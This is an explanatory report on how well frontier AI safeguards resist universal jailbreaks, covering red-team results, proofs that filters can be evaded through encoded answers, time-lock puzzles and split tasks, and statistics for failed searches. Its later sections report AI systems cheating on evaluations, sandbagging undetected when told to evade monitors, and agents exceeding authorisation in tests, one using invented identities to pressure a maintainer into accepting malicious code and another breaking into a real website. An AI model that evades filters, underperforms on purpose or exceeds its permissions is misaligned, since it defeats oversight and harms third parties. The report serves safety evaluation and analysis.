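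FAR.AI concludes that an attacker refused by one model can simply try another. For cyberattacks, switching helps only if the poorly guarded model is capable enough for the job. Someone who needs a skill that only Fable 5 or Sol has gains little from a jailbroken Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested the models' safeguards, not their skill at cyberattacks, so its results do not show how often attackers need such a skill.

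### Why AISI broke Sol and FAR.AI did not

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, while FAR.AI found none a few days after launch. The two tests had little in common, so both results can be right.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Sol | Pre-launch versions, which OpenAI improved between rounds | The public version, in the week of 13 July |
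| Access | Policy wording, the monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | The public interface only |
| Attacks | Repeated rounds by experts who could learn from the feedback | 1,500 fixed combinations |
| Tasks | Included long agentic work, such as exploit development | Written answers, sometimes after a scripted follow-up |
| What counted as universal | Consistent help with harmful work over many exchanges, in Davies' definition | Success on at least 75% of 72 requests in a subject |

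One explanation is that FAR.AI tested the system after OpenAI had fixed the problem. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. This is probably not the full explanation, because AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks in the fixed system.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks seems more important. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In Franco's figures for Fable 5, fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a template, succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts. Adaptive search succeeded 393 times in 7,826, a rate about 140 times as high. FAR.AI's combinations were more varied than Franco's fixed disguises, so adaptive search may have a smaller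 advantage over them, and Sol may behave differently from Fable 5.

GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. AISI's experts broke its safeguards in six hours, while all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on the public version failed. OpenAI had again changed the safeguards between the two tests. Running FAR.AI's attacks on the versions that AISI broke would distinguish between the two explanations. If the attacks also failed on those versions, the fixes could not explain FAR.AI's result.

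AISI tested the safeguards with an inside view of them, and an expert who can see which classifier reacted, and why, wastes less time on attacks that will not work. An outside attacker learns only that a request failed and risks losing the account with each attempt. A criminal of equal skill would therefore probably need longer than AISI's "hours". How much longer is unclear, because AISI's published results for Sol do not include a round without that extra information.

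The reasoning settings do not explain the difference. FAR.AI ran Sol at medium reasoning in the first stage and planned to use high reasoning for any attack that advanced. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have helped the attacks, but none of them reached the final count.

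## Can a safeguard be made resistant to every universal jailbreak?

Anthropic and OpenAI expect, from experience, that no model will be completely free of universal jailbreaks. In June, Anthropic also said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to at least some non-universal jailbreaks. But it said only that perfect resistance was not "currently" possible, which leaves open the possibility that a better method could achieve it.

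A model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak. Whether a useful model can resist all universal jailbreaks is a harder question. Computer scientists have proved several results that bear on it, but the proofs depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

### Filters that judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues studied filters that judge a text by its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. They began with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. A filter would need such a procedure to recognise every malicious program by its behaviour.

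Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones. They cite antivirus software as evidence that the difficulty also arises in practice. Antivirus software has never caught all malware, though people still find it worth running.

Their other proof does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any code the user specifies, and a filter receives only the encoded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful text in code. The filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse, so it must either allow every text or block every text.

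This proof depends on the filter seeing only the answer. A filter that also reads the request, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, can detect that the user asked for an encoded answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof does not cover such filters. These filters must still predict what complicated instructions will make a model do, which is difficult in general.

Even where the proof applies, an attack may be very slow. Glukhov and colleagues show that if a filter permits just two different answers, a user could in principle extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 10,000 characters would take 80,000 requests. This counts as a complete failure of the filter in the proof, although a developer could easily notice an account that sent that many requests of this kind.

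### Behaviour that training makes rare

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) examine the model's own training instead of outer filters. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the badly behaved component has a small weight, α. A prompt that fits this component better than the other increases its weight, much as evidence makes a hypothesis more probable.

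Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the whole model as close as the attacker likes to the badly behaved component. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two components, and ε is how much deviation from the bad component's behaviour the attacker will accept. Safety training can make α tiny, but the length of the prompt the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The researchers' experiments on Llama models suggest that β is between 5 and 20. If training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, ln(1/α) would rise by about 13.8, and the attacker would need at most three more sentences.

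In one experiment, a safety-trained version of Llama 2 stopped behaving well after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. The experiment tested the model's attitude, such as whether it was disagreeable. Developing an exploit also requires the model to stay competent through a long task, which the proof does not address.

The proof also assumes that the two components are clearly distinct and that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well real models fit these assumptions to future work. Their proof covers only the model itself, so a classifier outside it could still block the prompt or the answer. The result also does not apply to behaviour that training has removed completely.

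Wolf and colleagues found that refusals help the defender in a conversation. Each refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next and strengthens the good component, so the attacker has to write more. However, safety training seemed to make β about five times as large, which would mean that it makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. They present this as a conjecture.

### Filters weaker than the model

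A classifier that checks every conversation has to use much less computation than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference can be a weakness. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a long series of calculations that nobody can shorten to solve.

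In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Nor can it block every prompt that might contain a puzzle, because the proof requires it to accept ordinary prompts, and the attacker's prompts look just like them.

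Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which no fast filter of this kind works, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. They do not show that Fable 5 or Astra is such a model. They concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that theoretical weaknesses tend to become practical ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed only theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

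The filter in the proof also has no access to the model's internals. OpenAI's activation classifiers and Anthropic's linear probes do, so they might detect it if the model decoded a hidden request. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires this access, so their result supports using this kind of classifier, though it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work.

Ball and colleagues separately show that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise. As an example, they imagine a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. Dual-use work in cybersecurity poses a simpler version of this problem.

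### Why the proofs do not set a price

The proofs rule out some guarantees, such as a filter that works for every possible model. But a developer has to protect one particular system against people with limited time and money, and none of the proofs includes an estimate of how long those people would need to get past its safeguards.

Wolf and colleagues come closest, since their formula gives the length of a successful prompt. But a short prompt can still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess. They found theirs easily by training a copy of Llama 2 to misbehave and drawing the prompts from it. An outsider cannot retrain Fable 5 or Astra, because their weights are not public, and would have to draw prompts from another model and hope it was similar enough.

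A proof that a universal jailbreak exists would not show whether finding it takes an hour or ten years. Only testing can show that, and the answer depends heavily on who is attacking. AISI's experts, who could see how the safeguards reacted, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6 Sol, while FAR.AI's automated search of the public version found nothing.

### What happens over 100 turns

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects serious attacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns. Its threat model for GPT-5.6 prioritizes three kinds of disaster: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets malicious code spread between machines, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

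Suppose an attack takes 100 turns and each has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The table gives the probability for other cases.

| Chance of passing, per turn | All of 20 turns pass | All of 100 turns pass | All of 300 turns pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
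| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Even a safeguard that stops only one turn in 20 would almost always interrupt a long attack, but one that stops one turn in 1,000 usually would not.

These figures depend on the turns being independent, and a universal jailbreak removes that independence. If a method works on every turn in 95% of attacks and fails on every turn in the other 5%, the safeguards still let through 95% of turns on average, but the attack succeeds 95% of the time instead of 0.6%. A developer that measured only the average rate per turn could not tell the two cases apart.

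In a case from November 2026, Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, found a server on which someone had jailbroken a version of DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, with a single prompt of 78,000 characters. The model had attacked a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated companies and reached millions of patient records. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, told Metro that the model did not refuse once in more than 70 sessions over two weeks, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a refusal, 70 sessions without one would occur less than 3% of the time. The operator mostly checked on progress and set the next goal, sometimes in two-word messages.

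The case is weak evidence about the safeguards on Fable 5 or Astra. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its Flash models, so people can run them without any outer classifiers or account checks. Because the campaign had to defeat only the model's trained refusals, one prompt was enough for all of it.

A jailbreak can weaken the many-turns argument even if it fails on other tasks, as long as it covers the steps of one attack that the attacker cannot do another way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reflects this in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets the highest score for breadth if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

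The argument is also weaker if an attacker can carry code and notes over to a new account. If the developer closed the account after every block, an attacker who had to start over each time would need an average of about 169 attempts to complete 100 turns. An attacker who kept the work would lose an average of only about five accounts (100 × 0.05/0.95).

### Harmful work made of harmless requests

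Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues describe how a person can split a forbidden task into parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers. This could work for ransomware, for example, because it consists of functions that also occur in ordinary software.

A perfect classifier would not prevent this if it judged each conversation separately, because each request is acceptable by itself. The developer could block those requests only by also blocking much of ordinary programming.

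To divide a task, however, a person must know how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can be a strong requirement. In the extreme case, someone could obtain any text from a model by asking for one letter at a time, but would have to know the whole text beforehand. The method therefore helps experts, who save time, more than beginners, who do not know what to ask for. This requirement may offer less protection than it seems to, because a user can sometimes learn from a model how the parts fit together.

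Some steps are also hard to disguise by breaking them into smaller ones. If an attack depends on a flaw that only the best models can find, someone still has to get one of those models to find it. Anthropic tries to block this kind of search in Fable 5, but a defender looking for a difficult flaw would write the same request.

The method that led to the export controls in June could count as a jailbreak or as ordinary programming work, depending on where one draws the boundary of the safety margin. By Anthropic's account, it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

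Developers sometimes leave such a gap open. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from spring 2026 carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a network by presenting the work as an authorised test. LayerX told Anthropic, but the method still worked weeks later. Closing the gap might have stopped some attackers, but could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

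The best available defense against divided tasks is to look at more than one conversation. For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from a user's other conversations. This makes it harder to hide a plan by spreading it over a week. It works less well if the person uses several accounts, and a developer cannot see requests sent to another company's model.

### Removing the knowledge

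Other measures would protect people even when a model fails to refuse. The most thorough would be to remove dangerous abilities from the model, either by leaving certain material out of its training or by training it to unlearn that material. A jailbreak cannot draw out an ability that the model lacks, and the proof by Wolf and colleagues applies only to behaviour that the model can still produce.

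This is more promising in biology than in cybersecurity. Some of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialised facts and laboratory procedures. Medical researchers need these, but most users would hardly notice if they were missing. For the same reason, Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a very broad block on biology and spend the following weeks exempting harmless uses. An equally broad block on cybersecurity would have affected programmers, who are among Anthropic's main customers.

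An exploit developer needs to read unfamiliar code, understand how a program uses memory, form a theory about why it crashes and test that theory. A programmer who fixes bugs needs the same skills. If an AI developer removed these skills from a model, the model would get worse at writing and repairing software. Removing only facts about known flaws would leave the skills intact. Astra, for example, could exploit browser flaws that became public after its training data ended.

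Astra reached the Critical level even without the extra cybersecurity training that OpenAI reserves for models such as GPT-6 Cyber. Much of the dangerous skill seems to come with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which no company is likely to give up.

### Identity checks, limits and bans

Identity checks make it harder to replace a closed account. In the example of the 100 turns, the attacker lost about five accounts. Those are easy to replace if opening an account takes only an email address, but harder if each one requires a different person's identity document. OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. However, an identity check does not show what someone intends to do, and criminals can steal or borrow identities.

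Daily request limits can stop attacks that need very many attempts. At 1,000 requests a day, the extraction that needs 80,000 requests would take 80 days. Automated searches for jailbreaks also need many attempts. But an attacker who already has a universal jailbreak may need only a few hundred turns, and a programmer's AI agent can make that many calls in one task. A limit low enough to stop the attacker would make the model useless for long coding jobs. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could help in theory, but a limit that blocked the very long DeepSeek prompt would also block long files of ordinary source code.

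Account bans depend on the developer noticing misuse and being sure enough to act. Experts cited by The Spokesman-Review doubt that companies can do this reliably, because they have to watch so much activity and do not want to shut out legitimate users. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", so with Astra it has intermediate steps. It treats accounts that it considers higher risk more strictly, and it trained the model to adjust to users whom the company has flagged. A defender flagged by mistake then loses some answers instead of the whole account, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence.

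Rapid patching can protect users even when a jailbreak succeeds, provided they install the fix before the attacker has an exploit for the flaw. This protection applies whichever model the attacker uses, including one with no safeguards. But it fails where maintainers have a backlog, as they did after Glasswing, or where nobody can update equipment quickly, and it cannot help against a zero-day.

### The case that a high cost is enough

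The two parts of Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5, high cost and quick detection, reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a universal jailbreak costs $100,000 to find and can then be used against ten organisations a day. If the developer takes 30 days to notice, the attacker can reach 300 organisations at about $330 each. If the developer notices within one day, the attacker can reach only ten, at $10,000 each. Detecting the attack 30 times faster raises the cost per target as much as making the jailbreak 30 times as expensive to find.

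Many criminals look for the cheapest way to make money, so they would choose another method long before the cost reached $10,000 per target. OpenAI designs its safeguards partly against people of moderate skill and few resources who attack large numbers of poorly protected systems, and a high cost per target is well suited to deterring them.

A model's safeguards only have to delay attackers while defenders repair their systems, until models with downloadable weights catch up. After that, an attacker has little reason to spend money on jailbreaking the protected model. Removing an open model's refusals takes very little effort with newer tools, according to The Spokesman-Review.

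Detection has worked at least once against a capable opponent. Anthropic discovered through monitoring that a Chinese state-sponsored team was using Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The model's refusals had evidently not been enough, and the team was already attacking its targets by the time it was discovered. A government may also be willing to pay far more than $10,000 for a particular secret, so the cost does least to deter the attackers with the most resources.

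### The case that automation erodes it

Automated attackers could make jailbreaks cheaper to find. In the example, if the cost of finding one fell from $100,000 to $10,000, the developer would have to notice the jailbreak within about two and a half hours, instead of a day, to keep the attacker's cost at $10,000 per organisation.

OpenAI has already built an attacker of this kind. GPT-Red is a model that learns new attack strategies through repeated practice, and it can keep improving as OpenAI gives it more computing power. OpenAI says it is particularly strong at prompt injection, a related attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or file mislead a model. Other groups with enough money and expertise could train a similar model for jailbreaks.

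Attackers can search for jailbreaks where the developer cannot see them. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and then used directly on leading ones. An attacker could make thousands of failed attempts on a private computer and try only the most promising methods on the protected model. Monitoring and account bans would do little to hinder such a search. Some people who find a jailbreak also keep it secret so that the company cannot fix it.

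Developers can use automation too, and they have the advantage of being able to see how their own classifiers react, train against whatever they find and continue after launch, as OpenAI does. The published tests do not yet show automated attackers winning, since AISI's human experts appear to have done better against GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI's large automated search. The argument from automation is therefore mainly a forecast, but a plausible one, because models that get better at planning and programming are likely to get better at attacking safeguards too.

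Automation may cause trouble sooner by shortening the attack itself. Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours in OpenAI's tests, so someone with a universal jailbreak for a model of that ability would not need 30 days of access, or even two. Even if the developer closed the account the next morning, the attacker would already have the exploit and could keep using it without the model. A high cost combined with detection works best against people who need the model's help throughout a long campaign. To stop someone who needs only one exploit, the safeguards have to react while the model is still working on it.

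## What does a test that finds no jailbreak prove?

Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, and FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attacks. To conclude that attackers will find none either, we must assume that they will use the same kinds of methods as the testers, make about as many attempts and face the same system, and that the testers would have noticed a success. Without those assumptions, a failed search only sets an upper limit on how common jailbreaks are.

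### From zero successes to an upper limit

Suppose each attack has the same probability p of being a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. Then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a failed test, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this size would find at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

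After 1,500 failed attacks, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.2% per attack. Someone who made 10,000 more attempts of the same kind could therefore succeed as many as 20 times on average. The true number may also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

For FAR.AI's test, a limit of 0.2% is too low because the 500 expert-built attacks are not a random sample. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a limit of 0.3%, so as many as 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

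The attacks also resemble one another, because Timm and colleagues built all of them around 23 core strategies, the parts of an attack that carry the harmful request. If recognising a strategy lets a safeguard block nearly every attack based on it, the test amounts to about 23 independent trials instead of 1,500.

| What counts as one trial | Trials, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
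| Each attack | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Each randomly assembled attack | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Each core strategy | 23 | 12% |

The last row gives the chance that a new strategy comparable to the 23 would get through. The other parts of an attack matter too, so 23 is probably an undercount. But attackers look for new strategies, whereas developers can study most of the ones FAR.AI used.

### The cost of a search that fails

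The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose each dollar spent on searching has the same small chance of turning up a jailbreak, and finding one costs M dollars on average. A search that spends B dollars fails with probability e^(−B/M), which is 5% when M is about B/3. So if a $14,200 search found nothing, it would support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the average cost is above about $4,700, a third of the amount spent.

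Timm and colleagues describe FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol as the 95% limit, so dividing it by three would apply the correction twice. The figure is easy to mistake for money spent because FAR.AI's press release, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), mentions a search that never succeeded and puts the cost of finding a jailbreak "above $14,200 and rising". In the simple model above, testers would have to spend about $42,600 without success to support that limit.

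Some attackers will also find a jailbreak for much less than the average cost. If the average is $14,200, one attacker in 20 will succeed within about $730. If 20 attackers each spend that much, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does and shares the method, all 20 will have it for about $730 each.

Estimates of this kind also vary widely with the assumptions about the attacker. For cybersecurity on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24, apparently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The full report also estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable, counting near-copies only once. This estimate is $206 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply first, and $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in full. The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, although all three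 come from the same test. Timm and colleagues say that the choice of estimation method does not change the ranking of the models.

### How likely was the test to find one?

The value of a failed search depends on the test's power, which is its chance of finding a jailbreak if there is one, and on how likely a jailbreak seemed beforehand. Davies reported that his team at AISI had broken every system it tested, so an analyst might be 95% sure that experts can find a universal jailbreak in a new one. A test that finds none lowers that confidence only to about 90% if it had a 50% chance of finding such a jailbreak, but to 16% if it had a 99% chance.

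FAR.AI's search was large enough to detect weak safeguards. Of its 1,000 random attacks, 18 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Fable 5 had been equally weak, the chance of finding none in 1,000 attacks would have been about one in 80 million. The result is strong evidence that Fable 5 and Sol resist this kind of attack much better than Gemini does.

Finding no jailbreak is much weaker evidence that a model can resist experts like AISI's, who broke every pre-launch version of Sol, because they may be able to find jailbreaks that the test missed. FAR.AI warns in its press release that the test did not certify any model as secure.

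### Attackers choose their own methods

The rule of three applies only to further attempts drawn from the same pool as those tested. Attackers choose their own attacks, which can succeed at a very different rate. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks more than 25 times as often as its random ones. A success rate therefore measures how well a safeguard resists a particular kind of attacker.

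A real attacker can also learn from each refusal, so the attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed. A low upper limit on the success rate of fixed attacks like FAR.AI's therefore puts almost no limit on that of adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 140 times as often as fixed disguises in Franco's tests of Fable 5.

The public can also spend far more time than any group of testers. Suppose testers work for 1,000 hours and find no jailbreak. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average. Members of the public who are no better than the testers could then find as many as 300 in 100,000 hours, and publishing one may be enough to defeat the safeguards.

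### Forecasts from near misses

When testers report only that no attack succeeded, they discard information about how close each one came. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use this information. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails on one try might still succeed once in 10,000. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call a prompt's chance of success its elicitation probability. They measured it for every prompt in a small sample and used the highest values to predict what a much larger number of prompts would produce.

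The prediction relies on a pattern in Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate that factor by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the sample, after taking logarithms.

As an invented example, suppose that the best of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million tries (10^−6) and the best of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 prompts will succeed about once in 460 tries, the best of 100,000 about once in 60, and the best of a million about once in 15. A developer that tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen none succeed.

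To check the method, the researchers generated large sets of prompts asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for up to 90,000. The predicted risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

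Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the best prompt would work more than half the time.

A tenfold error is large for a release decision, but a rough forecast is still more informative than a result of zero jailbreaks. The method's main weakness is that it assumes future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt, and they forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They also studied single requests, so the method does not directly predict universal jailbreaks.

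With FAR.AI's 75% threshold, an attack that works on 70% of the requests adds no more to the total than one that never works. Testers could publish the best score that any attack reached, so that readers can see whether a model resisted easily or only just.

### Discovery curves and independent teams

When testers do find jailbreaks, they can get some idea of how many remain by plotting the number of different jailbreaks found against the hours spent. If the curve keeps rising steadily, many probably remain. If it flattens, either few remain or the testers have run out of ideas.

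Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate of the chance that the next discovery will be new. It is roughly the share of past discoveries that have turned up only once. If testers submit 40 reports and 10 of them describe methods that nobody else reported, the next report has about a one in four chance of describing a new method.

AISI's experts found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, so the curve had not flattened. OpenAI does not report how long each round took, which would show whether the fixes were making jailbreaks harder to find.

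Comparing the jailbreaks found by independent teams can also help estimate how many remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if one team finds 10 jailbreaks, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain.

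This method works only if the teams search independently and all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate.

The published tests are only partly independent. The four private organisations that attacked Sol had long worked with OpenAI and knew its methods and categories of harm. This makes them more efficient but may also lead them to overlook the same things. FAR.AI's random and expert-built attacks are built from the same components, so their two results of zero for Fable 5 do not count as separate confirmation.

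None of these methods is an accepted standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. The report is about biology, but developers' cybersecurity tests differ just as much.

### The system that users get

A test result applies to the system the testers attacked, which may not be the one users get. A configuration fault prevented AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The private organisations that tested Sol used a connection that OpenAI had built to mirror the product, so their results apply to the product only if the connection mirrored it accurately.

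Some differences between the tested system and the released one hardly matter. FAR.AI limited the length of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models, but found that the limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of them. Changes to the safeguards matter much more, and developers keep making them after launch, as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5.1's safeguards less restrictive. An older test can therefore become outdated even if attackers discover nothing new.

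A test also proves less once a developer has used it to fix the safeguards. When OpenAI strengthened Sol's safeguards, the success rate of its best automated attack fell from 10% to 0%. OpenAI had used that attack to decide what to strengthen, so the 0% result is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop other attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly describes checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These checks help confirm that old weaknesses have not returned, but they provide little evidence about new ones.

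Testers could keep a few of their jailbreaks secret until the developer had finished its fixes, and then try them. If the secret jailbreaks also failed, the fixes would probably block more than the reported examples.

### When the grader makes the mistake

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another AI model usually grades which attacks succeeded. When FAR.AI checked its AI graders against human labels, it found they had missed 23.6% of the real successes across all subjects. If a grader misses a share m of successes, the rule of three's upper limit on the success rate becomes 3/(n × (1 − m)), where n is the number of attacks. For 1,000 attacks and a miss rate of 23.6%, this raises the limit only from 0.3% to 0.39%.

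The bigger problem is that this miss rate was measured only on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which produced all 246 confirmed successes in the check. The researchers also examined 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a successful jailbreak. Nobody therefore knows how often the graders would miss a success on a well-defended model, whose harmful answers might be more guarded or less complete.

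People disagree about such answers too. In the first round of labelling, FAR.AI's staff marked five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks that the graders had missed. When reviewers rechecked the five without knowing the earlier verdicts, they decided that none was a jailbreak.

Graders can also make a model look worse than it is. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol failed if the grader flagged even one answer in a series of attempts as harmful. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would fail a 50-attempt test 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). OpenAI therefore expects the scores to fluctuate more as the number of attempts grows, and calls them directional rather than definitive.

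### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. In a jailbreak test, it might refuse more often than it would with a real user. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The model's recognition of a test does not carry over to separate classifiers, so this mainly affects tests of the model's own refusals and skills.

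Models can find out a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The drop may not be an improvement, because Sol might recognise tests just as often without mentioning it. Its guesses were also often wrong. In about 70% of samples from one of the sandbagging tests, Sol completely misunderstood what Apollo was measuring.

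Apollo found no sign of ordinary sandbagging in Sol, whose accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions incorrectly. But Sol's successor, Astra, could underperform on purpose without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. This does not show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, could also make safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI screened jailbreaks of Astra by how much of the model's ability remained under the jailbreak, so it would have rejected a working jailbreak if Astra had pretended to lose that ability. There is no evidence that Astra did this, and large-scale sandbagging is unlikely because Astra's other results were good enough to reach OpenAI's highest risk level. Sandbagging is a greater concern for a model that scores just below a risk threshold.

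Cheating distorts results in the other direction. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Sol tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's samples. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its measurement of the model robust.

### Tests that reached real targets

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards and give it realistic tools when they measure its capabilities. In the summer of 2026, this led to attacks on people and organisations outside the tests.

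AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

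In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team detected unusual data transfers, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

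Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did it because the task was difficult and they pursued it persistently. AISI had not specifically told them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

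Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. These figures do not give reliable rates, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in their 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 7% by the rule of three.

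OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an exercise at Irregular. Irregular had told OpenAI's models they had no internet access but had accidentally left them connected, and the exercise's fictional target had the same name as the real site. The model got in through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular had not identified any effects beyond the site's own data, though its investigation was still under way.

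### Fewer tests and safer ones

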